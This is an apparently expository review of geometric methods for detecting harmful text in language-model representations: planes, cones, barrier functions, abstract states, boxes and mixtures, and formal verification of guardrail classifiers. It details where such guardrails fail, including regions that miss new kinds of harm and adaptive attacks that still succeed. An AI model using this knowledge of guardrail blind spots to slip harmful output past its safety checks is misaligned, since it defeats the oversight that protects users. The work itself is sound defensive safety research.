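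On Qwen3.5-9B, this procedure chose two planes for 12 of the 14 categories and three for another. The paper reports no result for the remaining category. Uehara and colleagues explain that the sparse features line up with the distinctions that matter for safety, so two well-placed planes can replace many randomly placed ones. This is plausible, but the silhouette score needs at least two clusters to compare, so the procedure could not have chosen fewer than two planes. The result shows that two planes can be enough, but not that one would fail or that each kind of harm has two natural parts.

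Accuracy for the instruction-tuned model ranged from 94.9% for misinformation to 99.0% for drugs and weapons. For the base model, the procedure also selected two planes in 12 categories, but accuracy was as low as 80.6%, for non-violent unethical behaviour. A small number of planes therefore does not mean that they separate the texts well.

### Cones and curved boundaries

A half-space contains everything beyond its plane, however far off to the side. Uehara and colleagues therefore also tried cones, which open outwards from a point along a central axis. Their score for a text with features z is

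s(z) = (z − a) · φ̂ − ‖z − a‖ cos α,

where a is the tip of the cone, φ̂ is a vector of length 1 along the axis and α is the angle between the axis and the cone's surface. The score is positive if z lies inside the cone, and a text inside any cone counts as harmful. At α = 90° the cosine is zero and the cone becomes a half-space.

Take a cone with its tip at (3, 0), its axis along the first coordinate and an angle of 45°. Suppose the encoder maps a new kind of threat to (6, 1) and a harmless cookery question to (5, −7). Both points break the rule x₁ ≤ 3, so that rule classifies both as harmful. The cone includes the threat, which scores 3 − 3.16 × 0.71 = 0.76, but excludes the cookery question, which scores 2 − 7.28 × 0.71 = −3.15.

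Cones are harder to train. If the axis starts in a poor direction, training widens the angle to compensate, and a wide cone gives little information about where the axis should point. The angle then tends to reach 90°. Uehara and colleagues avoided this by training the axis first, then the angle, then both together. The angles settled near 50° for child abuse and self-harm but between 70° and 90° for most categories, so many of the cones were close to half-spaces.

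When Uehara and colleagues trained one model on all the categories, cones reached 95.6% accuracy and planes reached 94.0%. They attribute the gap to the lengths of the planes' weight vectors, which varied widely, while the cone formula gives every axis the same length. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which shape suits harmful text better.

All these accuracies are for English examples from BeaverTails, which also supplied the training examples. Uehara and colleagues ran no adaptive attacks and no tests on new kinds of harm. The results were much weaker on a separate set of 482 prompts with Qwen2-1.5B. Compared with the model alone, adding the planes raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but reduced the share of helpful prompts that got through from 96.5% to 89.3%.

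Tran and colleagues allow the boundary to curve. Their method, BarrierSteer, trains several small neural networks b₁, b₂ and so on, and counts a vector h as safe if bₖ(h) ≥ 0 for all of them. It then applies a technique from control engineering, where a "barrier function" keeps a machine such as a robot within safe limits. At each token, BarrierSteer looks for the smallest change to the vector's movement u that satisfies

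∇B(h) · u + αB(h) ≥ 0.

Here B is a smooth function that never exceeds the lowest of the bₖ, ∇B is the direction in which B rises fastest, and α is now the steering strength. Inside the safe region, B is positive, so the vector may move towards the edge, but more slowly the closer it gets. Outside the region, B is negative, and the vector must move in a way that increases B.

Tran and colleagues prove that a vector inside the safe region stays there and that the violation of a vector outside it shrinks by at least a factor of e^(−α) at each step. For Qwen2-1.5B they used α = 0.01, which guarantees a reduction of only about 1% per step. The theorem assumes that the barriers are smooth and that a straight-line approximation describes how the vector moves in one step. It is relevant to harm only if the learned barriers capture the intended safety property, which the proof can't establish. Tran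 and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies to the model's internal vectors and not to the text it writes.

In their tests, the average success rate of nine attacks on Ministral-8B fell from 51.2% to 0.8%. An adaptive attack still succeeded 19.6% of the time, and 53% against Gemma-2-9B. Curved boundaries seem to work better than flat ones. In another experiment, Qwen2-1.5B produced harmful text in 22.8% of cases without steering, 2.9% with flat boundaries and 0.9% with curved ones. Certification would be harder, though, because a verifier would have to analyse the barrier networks as well as the classifier's head.

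### Dividing the space into states

*ReGA* (Wei, Wu and Sun, 2026) divides the whole space into cells instead of training a boundary. It takes vectors from a model's middle layer, keeps the 8 directions along which the vectors vary most, and uses k-means to form 32 clusters, called abstract states. Each state's score is the share of its examples that are safe. A text passes through a sequence of states as the model processes it, so *ReGA* also records how often safe texts move from one state to another. The final score is the sum of the state and transition scores over the last three tokens, and a low total indicates a harmful text.

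This method needs little data. Wei and colleagues used 64 harmful and 256 safe prompts, and the same numbers of complete conversations. Averaged over six models, the AUC was 97.5% for new prompts from the same sources and 98.5% for conversations. On harmful texts from other datasets, the method caught 87% or 83%, depending on the threshold. For the weakest model, Koala, it caught only about half.

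The two scores treat unfamiliar text differently. A new vector gets the score of the nearest cluster, even if the vector is far from every example. The transition score comes only from safe texts, so any unusual movement lowers it, whether or not the text resembles a known harm. Wei and colleagues can therefore flag a new kind of attack without an example of it, but they may also flag harmless text that is merely unusual.

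### When the region is itself a classifier

A boundary trained on both harmful and harmless examples is a classifier. Tran and colleagues call the same function a classifier, a constraint or a barrier function, depending on how they use it. Calling the function a specification as well wouldn't make it more accurate.

Suppose a verifier proves that a guardrail flags every vector outside a learned safe polytope. This shows that the guardrail agrees with the polytope about those vectors, but both are learned, and either or both may be wrong. If the polytope wrongly places a news report about threats on the harmful side, the guardrail must also flag the report to pass. If the polytope places the ballot comment on the safe side, the guardrail can miss it and still pass.

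A box around harmful examples can also be wrong, for instance in its empty corners. But its rule, that the classifier must flag anything within the range of those examples, is simple enough to state and dispute. The line between a specification and a detector isn't perfectly sharp, since the boxes that Casadio and colleagues shrink also depend on harmless examples. The most important difference is how people treat a disagreement with the classifier. A region serves as a specification if they have good reason to side with it over the classifier. A detector only has to be right often enough to be useful, so nobody needs to assume that it is right in any particular case.

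Proving that two classifiers agree can still be worthwhile. A company that replaces a guardrail's head might want proof that the new head flags everything the old one did, particularly if people have spent months checking the old one's decisions. Developers can also learn from disagreements. When the verifier returns SAT, it can supply a vector on which the two classifiers differ, and developers can look for real texts with similar vectors and have people judge them.

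Agreement is better evidence if the two classifiers were trained on different examples, labelled by different annotators. If both were trained on AEGIS 2.0, they probably share its labelling errors and gaps. If they also share an encoder, they will both miss any harmful text that the encoder places among harmless ones.

### Open regions and unseen harms

Unlike a box, a half-space has a boundary on only one side and extends without end beyond it. Suppose the known threats fill a box with x₁ between 3.5 and 4.5 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. A new threat at (6, 1) falls outside the box but inside the half-space x₁ > 3. A half-space can therefore catch a more extreme or differently worded version of a known harm, because only the position along one direction matters. But this half-space also includes the cookery question at (5, −7) and vast areas where nobody has seen any text.

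Neither region helps with a harm that lies in a new direction. If the encoder places instructions for self-harm at (−4, −1), the box doesn't contain them and they satisfy both of the polytope's rules. A safe polytope excludes everything unfamiliar only if it is closed on all sides, which takes at least 4,097 planes in a space of 4,096 dimensions. With 30 planes, the safe region extends to infinity in some directions, and a new harm in one of those directions counts as safe. The added layer in Safety Polytope bends the planes, so this count doesn't apply to it exactly, but no term in its training loss makes the safe region close around the safe examples.

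It is also almost impossible for a linear head to flag every point in an open region. For example, the head from the earlier example, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, fails if it must flag everything with x₁ > 3. At (4, 100) the logit is 8 − 100 − 0.5 = −92.5, so the verifier returns SAT. A similar counterexample exists for any linear head whose weights don't point in exactly the same direction as the plane's, because moving far enough within the region makes the logit negative. The only exception is a head that ignores its input and flags everything.

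The counterexample at (4, 100) is unlikely to correspond to any real text. A developer can exclude such points by adding outer limits, such as the range of all the vectors recorded for harmful and harmless texts. If x₂ has to lie between −1 and 5, the logit stays above 2 × 3 − 5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the verifier returns UNSAT. If the upper limit is 6 instead, the logit can fall to almost −0.5 and the verifier returns SAT, so the result depends on where the developer sets the limit.

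## Measuring how well the region fits the harm

A box contains all of its construction examples because of how it is drawn, so those examples can't show whether it fits the harm. The usual test is to hold back some texts, draw the region around the rest, and count how many of the held-back texts fall inside. Two figures summarise the count:

region recall = harmful test texts inside the region / all harmful test texts

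region precision = harmful test texts inside the region / all test texts inside the region

Suppose someone tests a region with 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, and 60 of the harmful and 20 of the harmless ones fall inside. Region recall is 60% and region precision is 60/80, or 75%. A certificate leaves out much of the harm when recall is low, and the specification requires the classifier to flag a lot of harmless text when precision is low.

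Kezins and colleagues define the second measure, precision, differently, as "the frequency of benign activations correctly excluded" from the region, which statisticians call specificity. In the example that would be 80%. Their results fit either definition. Their box for Llama-3.1-8B contained 23 of 100 harmful test texts, with a reported precision of 89%. That means the box also contained 3 of the 100 harmless texts under the usual definition, or 11 under theirs. For GPT-2, the counts are about 65 and 44. They also report F1 scores, which normally combine recall with precision in the usual sense, so they probably used the usual definition.

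Precision in the usual sense also depends on what share of the test texts are harmful. If only 1 text in 100 were harmful, as might happen in ordinary chatbot traffic, a region containing 83% of harmful and 65% of harmless texts would have a precision of about 1%. The percentage of harmless texts that fall inside the region is therefore worth reporting as well, because it doesn't depend on how common harmful texts are.

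### The fit of the boxes and mixtures

Kezins and colleagues drew their test regions from 9,900 harmful ToxiGen records and tested them on another 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones. The boxes gave these results:

| Region | GPT-2 recall | GPT-2 precision | Llama recall | Llama precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single box | 83% | 56% | 23% | 89% |
| Boxes around clusters | about 61% | about 65% | at most 28% | about 64% |

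In GPT-2, clustering raised precision but lowered recall, as expected with smaller boxes. In BERT, the cluster boxes had precision near 100% but lower recall than the single box.

The Llama result is odder. With a box for each cluster, recall rose slightly, and on the usual definition the number of harmless texts inside rose from 3 to about 16. Both could rise because each cluster's box has its own rotation and can extend outside the single box. If all the boxes had the same axes, every cluster's box would lie inside the single box, and neither could rise. The choice of axes evidently affects the results a good deal.

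A Gaussian mixture with diagonal covariances reached a recall of up to 97% for Llama. Most of this improvement follows from the density cut-off, which is set so that 95% of the construction examples fall inside the region. About the same share of new texts from the same source should fall inside, unless the mixture fits the construction examples too closely. A recall of 97% therefore shows that this mixture did not overfit, but not that the region describes harm well, since a region covering the whole space would have a recall of 100%. Kezins and colleagues observe that diagonal covariances favour recall and full covariances favour precision.

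They also used these tests to choose the minimum cluster size and the number of mixture components. The best figure from several settings probably overstates the fit somewhat, because part of its lead may be luck with these 200 records. Using a separate set of records for the final measurement would have avoided this. For the verification itself, they redrew the regions from all 10,000 harmful records, so none of those records were left to test the final version.

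### What 100 test texts can show

Kezins and colleagues write that "no error bars are applicable" because their procedure always gives the same output for the same data. That is true of the proofs. But region recall is an estimate of how many harmful texts in general would fall inside, and another 100 texts would have given a different figure. A standard 95% interval for a proportion (the Wilson interval) gives the following ranges:

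| Reported recall | Plausible range |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, single box: 83% | 74% to 89% |
| Llama, single box: 23% | 16% to 32% |
| Llama, clusters: 28% | 20% to 37% |
| Llama, diagonal mixture: 97% | 92% to 99% |

The gap between GPT-2 and Llama is far too large to be due to chance. The gain from clustering Llama's examples is five texts, and it is the best result of several attempts, so it may not be real. The precision of Llama's single box is even less certain, because only about 26 test texts fell inside it. Using the usual definition of precision, the reported 89% could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 96%.

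These ranges assume that the test texts are independent of one another and of the construction examples. ToxiGen records often share sentences in their prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The test also can't show how well the region would work on text from another source. Small tests are particularly weak evidence that a region contains no harmless text. If none of 100 harmless texts falls inside, the true share could still be about 3%, or 30,000 of every million harmless texts.

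A larger test would have been easy to run, because ToxiGen has many times more statements than the test used, and checking whether a vector lies in a box takes almost no time. With 1,000 harmful test texts, the range around 23% would have been about 20% to 26%.

### Why Llama's box misses so much

Kezins and colleagues attribute the low recall to the way Llama arranges harmful text. They say the larger model spreads its representations over "a vast and highly dispersed manifold", meaning a large curved surface within the space, and a tight box captures only part of it. They suggest this dispersion may be why Llama is the most accurate of the three classifiers. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute the low recall to the number of dimensions. A simple calculation, which they do not make, shows how much that number could explain without any difference in arrangement.

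Take one coordinate and N construction examples, and add one new text from the same source. Each of the N + 1 values is equally likely to be the lowest, so the new text is the lowest with probability 1/(N + 1), and the highest with the same probability. It falls within the examples' range with probability 1 − 2/(N + 1). For N = 9,900, that is 99.98%. The text has to pass this test on every coordinate. If the d coordinates are independent, the chance that it falls inside the box is

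(1 − 2/(N + 1))^d.

For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, the formula gives an expected recall of 44%. Kezins and colleagues don't state which sizes of BERT and GPT-2 they used. If they used the base version of BERT and the smallest GPT-2, which have 768 coordinates, the expected recall is 86% for both. If they used the next larger versions, which have 1,024, it is 81%.

The recall of a box does not depend on how far apart the examples are. If every coordinate were ten times larger, the box would be ten times wider and the same texts would fall inside. But recall can fall when the examples vary in many unrelated directions, and a model with more coordinates has more room for such variation.

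GPT-2's recall of 83% is close to the predicted 86%, but Llama's 23% is well below the predicted 44%. Real coordinates are not independent. This usually raises recall, because the misses fall on fewer texts if a text that is extreme on one coordinate tends to be extreme on others. In the worst case, where every miss falls on a different text, a box with fixed axes would still have an expected recall of at least 17% for Llama. Dependence between coordinates could therefore explain Llama's 23%, but only if the misses hardly overlapped.

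The rotation is a more likely cause. The calculation assumes that the axes are fixed before anyone looks at the construction examples, but Kezins and colleagues chose the axes to fit those examples. The procedure finds directions in which the examples happen to vary little and draws the box narrowly there. New texts were not used to choose these directions, so they vary more along them than the construction examples did.

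With 9,900 examples in 4,096 dimensions, this effect can be severe. Suppose the true spread is the same in every direction and follows a bell curve. By a standard result about random matrices, the examples' variance in the narrowest direction is only about 13% of the true variance. The box extends to about 1.4 true standard deviations on each side, so about 17% of new texts fall outside it in that direction alone, compared with 0.02% for a fixed axis. Hundreds of directions would be nearly as narrow, so practically no new text would fall inside the box. Llama's recall of 23% is higher than that, so its vectors don't fit these assumptions. The calculation still shows that the number of dimensions and the rotation are enough to produce very low recall.

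Overfitting also explains why BERT's recall fell as Kezins and colleagues added full-covariance components to the Gaussian mixtures. For ideal Gaussian data with 768 coordinates and 9,900 examples, a single full-covariance component would contain about half of new texts instead of 95%. Three components that shared the examples equally would contain almost none. A diagonal covariance has far fewer numbers to estimate, so it largely avoids the problem, which is consistent with Llama's 97% recall.

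Some experiments could separate the two explanations:

1. Choose 768 of Llama's 4,096 coordinates at random, then rotate, draw the box and measure recall as before. If recall rises to about GPT-2's level, the number of dimensions is a sufficient explanation. If it stays far lower, Llama's vectors must differ in some other way. The rotation has to be part of this test, because a box with fixed axes in 768 dimensions has an expected recall of at least 84% whatever the arrangement.
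2. Find the rotation from one half of the examples and draw the box around the other half. If recall rises sharply, the fitted axes were the problem.
3. Keep all 4,096 coordinates and use more examples. With about 52,800, Llama would have as many examples per dimension as GPT-2 had, and ToxiGen is probably large enough to supply them.

### Convex hulls do even worse

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) report a close precedent for the first of these experiments in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They measured how often a new data point lies in the convex hull of the training data, using different numbers of coordinates. They randomly selected 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 coordinates that the image network ResNet18 computes for each picture, then checked whether new pictures from the ImageNet collection lay in the convex hull of a million others. The hull contained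 90% of the new pictures with 10 coordinates, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

A box excludes new points much more slowly than a hull as dimensions are added. By the formula above, a new point has a 99.4% chance of falling inside a box with 30 independent coordinates built from only 9,900 examples. The box limits points only along its 30 coordinate axes, whereas a hull also limits them in every diagonal direction.

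Balestriero and colleagues also cite a theorem for points drawn uniformly at random from a ball. As the dimension d grows, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull of the existing examples if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d of them, and almost certainly inside if there are more. In 768 dimensions, the threshold is about 5 × 10¹¹² examples. Collecting more harmful texts will therefore not make their hull contain new ones.

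Real representations may need fewer examples if they vary in only a few ways, but Balestriero and colleagues show that this depends on whether the variation is flat or curved. When they placed points on a flat four-dimensional slice of a larger space, adding dimensions around the slice did not change the number of examples needed. But when they placed the points along a one-dimensional path that turned through every dimension, the number still grew exponentially, because a hull has to contain the whole space that the path winds through.

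In a reply, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) straightens out the curve before checking whether test images lie in the hull of the training images. The experiments used small networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, with 128 numbers in the last hidden layer. For each network, Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the 128 numbers into a few and then reconstructs them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and most test images did lie in the hull in this compressed space.

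Among small image networks, the more accurate ones also needed fewer numbers. This counts against the suggestion that Llama is accurate because it spreads harmful text widely, but the result may not carry over to a language model with 8 billion parameters.

A hull in the compressed space would be an awkward specification for a guardrail. When the autoencoder decodes it into the classifier's coordinates, the hull becomes a thin curved sheet. Real texts lie near the sheet but rarely exactly on it, so a proof about the sheet would not cover them. A developer would have to thicken the sheet by some margin and justify that margin.

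Both papers also give reasons not to rely too heavily on whether a point is inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues note that networks classify images well even though nearly all new images lie outside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot found that a test image's distance from the training examples predicted errors better than whether it was inside the hull. The same may hold for harmful text. A comment just outside a box is probably no less toxic than one just inside it, and a point well inside an empty corner of the box may be far from any known toxic comment.

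### The trade-off between proving and covering

If a verifier certifies a region, the certificate also covers every smaller region inside it. A developer can therefore make certification easier by shrinking the region until it contains only the construction examples that the classifier already flags. Casadio and colleagues measured how shrinking regions affects the share of a set of new sentences that lie in them, which they call "generalisability". They call the share of regions that a verifier can certify "verifiability".

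For the new sentences, they automatically altered the questions in their robot and medical datasets, for example by misspelling a word. This produced 144,500 variants of the robot questions and 11,209 of the medical ones. The table gives results for a network without special training and the verifier ERAN:

| Regions | Robot: certified | Robot: variants inside | Medical: certified | Medical: variants inside |
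|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube around each sentence, ±0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cube around each sentence, ±0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around each sentence and its variants | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| One box for the category, shrunk | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

Nearly all of the smallest cubes are certified, but they are nearly empty. Those for the medical questions contain 10 of the 11,209 variants. Anyone who chose cubes only by the share of regions certified would choose these, and the proofs would cover almost none of the variants.

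Boxes around a sentence and its variants do better than cubes of similar volume, particularly on the medical questions. Casadio and colleagues conclude that shape matters as well as size. The category box for the robot questions contains only 3 percentage points more of the variants than the small boxes do, although its volume is more than 10¹⁹ times their average. In 30 dimensions, that ratio is equivalent to making a box only about 4.6 times as wide in each direction.

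The comparison somewhat favours the small boxes. Casadio and colleagues built them from the same kinds of alterations they used to make the test sentences, and every test sentence is a near copy of one in the dataset. Region recall, as Kezins and colleagues measured it, is a harder test because the held-out records are separate records rather than near copies. The 47.7% figure also counts all the boxes, most of which ERAN could not certify.

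Training can improve one side of the trade-off without harming the other. During training, Casadio and colleagues searched each box for the point that the network handled worst and trained the network to classify it correctly. Marabou, a more exact verifier, then certified 45% of the boxes around robot questions and their word-level variants, up from 12%. The boxes did not change, so they contained as many variants as before. Just adding the variants to the training data did not raise the certified share and often reduced it. For the category box, the result stayed at 0% even after training on the box itself.

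In the later experiments, the count appears to include only the variants inside certified boxes, which makes it more useful. These experiments also excluded altered sentences whose vectors pointed in too different a direction from the original's. For medical questions, the best networks certified 73% of the boxes, and those boxes contained 71% of the variants. For robot questions, they certified 22% of the boxes, which contained 22% of the variants.

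### Harmless sentences in a certified region

A certified region can still contain sentences that don't belong there. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error and measure it as the percentage of regions that contain at least one sentence from the wrong class. They altered questions from outside the target category and checked whether any of the altered versions fell inside the regions.

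The medical boxes contained none of 12,709 such sentences. In the worst case for the robot questions, 3 of 3,400 boxes contained at least one, an embedding error of 0.09%. Together these 3 boxes contained 101 of the 40,270 sentences tested. Casadio and colleagues conclude that the problem is real but not severe.

The percentage probably understates the problem. The number of faulty boxes changed when a different network was tested on the same boxes, so the count seems to include only errors in certified boxes, while the percentage is out of all 3,400. In the worst case, the verifier had certified only about 744 boxes, which would make the error rate 0.4%. For the network without special training, it would be 1 in about 87, or roughly 1.1%.

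Some of these errors may lie in the labels. One sentence in the wrong class was "are robot you you a", which the dataset's creators excluded as ungrammatical, although it closely resembles a scrambled version of a genuine question. Other errors arose from automatic rewording. Two people checked a sample of robot questions that a language model had rephrased, and judged that 20% and 24% of them no longer belonged in the category. A box built from such sentences may include harmless text from the start, and having them in the test set makes the share of variants inside the box harder to interpret.

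Embedding error is a sensible measure for thousands of small boxes, where a developer can delete the few faulty ones. It is of little use for a single box around a whole category, because it can only be 0% or 100%. The boxes that Kezins and colleagues drew for Llama and GPT-2 would both score 100%, even though one contained about 3 of the 100 harmless test texts and the other about 65.

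## Checking a classifier against the region and reading the result

A box contains infinitely many vectors, but for a linear head the verifier only has to check the corner with the lowest score, which it can find with simple arithmetic.

### The lowest score in a box

Kezins and colleagues prove that this one corner decides the answer for the whole box. If lⱼ and uⱼ are the lower and upper limits of coordinate j, the proof runs as follows:

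1. The sigmoid rises whenever the logit rises, so the vector with the lowest logit also has the lowest score.
2. The logit is the bias plus one term wⱼxⱼ for each coordinate. Inside a box, each coordinate can take any value between its limits whatever the others are, so every term can reach its own minimum at the same time.
3. If the weight wⱼ is positive, the term is smallest at the lower limit lⱼ. If the weight is negative, the term is smallest at the upper limit uⱼ.
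4. Together these choices pick out one corner, x*, with the logit

z_min = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + min(w₂l₂, w₂u₂) + … + b.

If z_min is above the logit threshold ln(τ/(1 − τ)), every vector in the box has a logit above it too, and the answer is UNSAT. If not, x* is a vector in the box that the classifier misses, and the answer is SAT. The check never ends in "unknown". It takes two multiplications per coordinate, or 8,192 for Llama-3.1-8B. For a rotated box, the same formula applies with the rotated weights. Kezins and colleagues estimate that reproducing their study, including training three classifiers, takes about 4 hours of GPU time.

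Proofs through transformer layers are much harder. The verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a benchmark of transformers that classify small images. The benchmark's designers gave the networks only two or three layers so that verifiers would have a chance of verifying them.

Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the head on the corner and looking at the score. In the competition, when two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues likewise accept the SAT answer only if its counterexample works when they run the network on it. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

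Computers round numbers, so a vector very close to the threshold can pass on one machine and fail on another. Until 2026 the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance. They stopped because the tolerance effectively changed the specification, so two opposite answers could both count as correct. A counterexample whose output misses by no more than 0.0001 still earns its tool full points, but it no longer overrules another tool's proof. A guardrail developer can avoid ambiguity in such borderline cases by publishing z_min along with the answer, since SAT alone doesn't distinguish a box that fails by 0.0001 from one that fails by 50.

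### Three comments and one classifier

The three toxic comments A (1, 0.2), B (0.2, 1) and C (0.8, 0.8) show how much the result of the check depends on the region. A classifier head with weights 2 and 1, a bias of −1 and a threshold of 0.5 (a logit of zero) gives logits of 1.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 1.4 for C, so it flags all three.

The single box runs from 0.2 to 1 on both axes. Both weights are positive, so the lowest logit is at the lower limit of each coordinate, (0.2, 0.2). It is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, which gives a score of 0.40, and the verifier returns SAT. The missed vector is the empty corner. The other regions give a different answer:

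| Region | Vector with the lowest logit | Lowest logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single box | (0.2, 0.2), an empty corner | −0.4 | SAT |
| Cluster box around A and C | (0.8, 0.2), an empty corner | 0.8 | UNSAT |
| Cluster box around B | B | 0.4 | UNSAT |
| Single box, rotated | B | 0.4 | UNSAT |
| Convex hull | B | 0.4 | UNSAT |

The classifier and the comments are the same in every row. Rotating the box by 45 degrees changes the result from SAT to UNSAT because the rotated box leaves out the corner at (0.2, 0.2).

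Lowering the threshold has the same effect. At any threshold below 0.40, the classifier flags everything in the single box. The highest threshold at which any box can pass is the score at x*, so a developer can get a certificate for any box by lowering the threshold far enough and accepting the resulting false alarms.

### How the thresholds were set

Kezins and colleagues used two thresholds for each classifier and chose both with the help of 100 harmful and 100 harmless ToxiGen records. What they call the optimal threshold has the highest value of Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing that *ChatGPT-Enhanced ROC Analysis (CERA)* defines as

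J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

Sensitivity is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless texts that it does not flag. J, their sum minus 1, is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. At the optimal thresholds, J was 0.60 for GPT-2, 0.80 for BERT and 0.97 for Llama.

The rule gives one percentage point of missed harm the same weight as one point of false alarms, however rare harmful texts are. At its optimal threshold, GPT-2 flagged 85 of the 100 harmful records and 25 of the 100 harmless ones. If 100 out of 10,000 messages were harmful, the same rates would produce 85 correct alarms and 2,475 false ones, so few companies would consider that threshold optimal.

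The second threshold, which Kezins and colleagues call pessimistic, is the lowest score that any of the 100 harmful records received, so a classifier using it catches all 100. For GPT-2 and BERT, this threshold is much lower than the optimal threshold, so the classifiers also flag most harmless records. For Llama, the two thresholds are equal.

Picking a threshold and measuring performance on the same texts tends to make a classifier look more accurate than it is. Medical researchers know the problem well. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* (2025) warns that cutoffs chosen from the data can overstate a test's accuracy, particularly in small samples. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in diagnostic accuracy estimates due to data-driven cutoff selection*, add that this practice sometimes leads researchers who find an unusual optimal cutoff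 in a small study to argue that the group they studied needs its own cutoff. Differences between the thresholds of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama may likewise be partly due to which 200 records happened to be in the test.

### The verification results

The table combines the verification results of Kezins and colleagues with the classifiers' performance on the 200 test records. The number of harmless records each classifier flagged was calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

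| Classifier and threshold | Harmful records flagged (of 100) | Harmless records flagged (of 100) | Single box | Cluster boxes | Mixture probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, optimal (0.37) | 85 | 25 | SAT | SAT | 0.90 |
| GPT-2, pessimistic (0.15) | 100 | 83 | SAT | SAT | 0.98 |
| Llama, both (0.80) | 100 | 3 | SAT | SAT | 0.80 |
| BERT, optimal (0.48) | 86 | 6 | SAT | SAT | 0.55 |
| BERT, pessimistic (0.13) | 100 | 59 | SAT | SAT | 1.00 |

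Every box configuration returned SAT. Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three classifiers have "safety holes" and that none provides a strict guarantee over the region of harm. They add that good test results and formal safety are different things, so red-teaming can't replace verification.

The answers are mathematically correct, but how much they reveal about the classifiers depends on what running the classifiers on the 10,000 construction examples would already have shown.

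### What a region adds to testing the examples

With a linear head, certifying the convex hull of the examples is equivalent to testing them one by one, because no weighted average of the examples has a lower logit than the lowest-scoring example. A proof about a box therefore adds to testing only in the parts of the box outside the hull. These are the empty corners and edges, where there is the least reason to think a vector represents harmful text. In the example, the single box fails only in these parts.

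The published table has ten distinct box results, counting Llama's once for each kind of box, and five of them were certain before anyone calculated a corner. Kezins and colleagues ran the classifiers on the construction examples and report lowest scores of 0.002 for GPT-2, 0.003 for Llama and 0.070 for BERT. All three scores are below both of the classifier's thresholds. A single box contains every construction example, so it contained known misses, and checking it could only return SAT.

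The outcome for the cluster boxes was less certain in advance, because HDBSCAN leaves some examples out as noise. If any missed example belonged to a cluster, a SAT result was again inevitable. If all the missed examples were noise, any that fell inside a box did so by chance, and the SAT results may have come from corners of the boxes that contain no examples. Kezins and colleagues don't report which happened.

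The published results also give one answer for all of a classifier's cluster boxes together, and that answer is SAT if even one box fails. With a minimum cluster size of 25, Llama's 10,000 examples could have formed up to 400 clusters, and the answer would be the same whether 1 box failed or all 400. The percentage of boxes proved, which Casadio and colleagues report for their networks, would have been more informative. It would also have been unambiguous here because the corner formula always gives a definite answer, whereas a box that the verifier cannot prove for their deeper networks may or may not contain a miss.

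### The reply that the misses are real

Kezins and colleagues argue that the SAT answers reflect real failures, not just badly fitting boxes, because known harmful records scored far below the thresholds.

The reply does show that the classifiers miss records that their specification labels harmful, whether or not an empty corner corresponds to a text. But it also means that ordinary testing found the failures. Sorting 10,000 scores would have revealed them, and how many there were, without any box. The evidence therefore doesn't support the broader claim that verification exposed something testing had missed. Some of the low scores may not be errors, since people disagree with many of ToxiGen's toxic labels, and one missed exchange ends with the harmless remark about Philadelphia.

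The results would have been more interesting if the classifiers had flagged all 10,000 records. The single boxes would probably still have returned SAT, based on a rough calculation that is not in the paper. The calculation assumes that the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, and that they contribute equally to the variation in the logit. The lowest logit among 10,000 examples is then typically about 3.85 standard deviations below the average. At the worst corner of the box, every coordinate is at its unfavourable extreme at once, so the logit is about 3.85 × √d standard deviations below the average, where d is the number of coordinates. That is 107 standard deviations for 768 coordinates and 246 for Llama's 4,096.

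The corner is less extreme if the head relies mainly on a few directions, and no more extreme than the examples if it relies on only one. Unless the head relies on so few directions, a classifier would need an unrealistically large safety margin to pass, so even a very good one tends to fail when checked against a box around a whole category.

Designers of verification benchmarks try to exclude cases that are too easy to decide. For the image transformers in the competition, the designers first attacked every case with a standard search for misclassified inputs, restarting it 1,000 times. They dropped the cases in which the attack succeeded and those that a basic method could easily prove, and kept a random selection of the rest. Ladner and colleagues note that hardly any of the remaining cases have a counterexample, so the benchmark may not expose a verifier that wrongly returns UNSAT.

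A guardrail developer can apply the same filter at almost no cost by scoring the construction examples first. There are then three possibilities:

- Some examples score at or below the threshold. A single box will return SAT, so there is no need to run the check yet. People should read the missed texts, correct any wrong labels, and retrain the classifier if the misses are real.
- All the examples pass, but the corner fails. The SAT answer is now new information, though it concerns a part of the box with no examples. The developer has to find out whether any text can land there, or draw a tighter region.
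- The corner passes as well. The verifier returns UNSAT, and the certificate covers the entire box.

### Where the mixture probability comes from

A Gaussian mixture avoids the problem of the worst corner, because vectors that combine many extremes have almost no probability. The calculation again relies on the head being linear. If a vector follows a Gaussian distribution, any weighted sum of its coordinates follows a one-dimensional bell curve. For component c, with centre μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c, the logit has

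mean m_c = wᵀμ_c + b and variance s_c² = wᵀΣ_c w.

Let t be the logit threshold, and let Φ(v) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. The share of component c above the threshold is 1 − Φ((t − m_c)/s_c). Weighting the components by their π gives the probability for the whole mixture:

P = π₁[1 − Φ((t − m₁)/s₁)] + … + π_K[1 − Φ((t − m_K)/s_K)].

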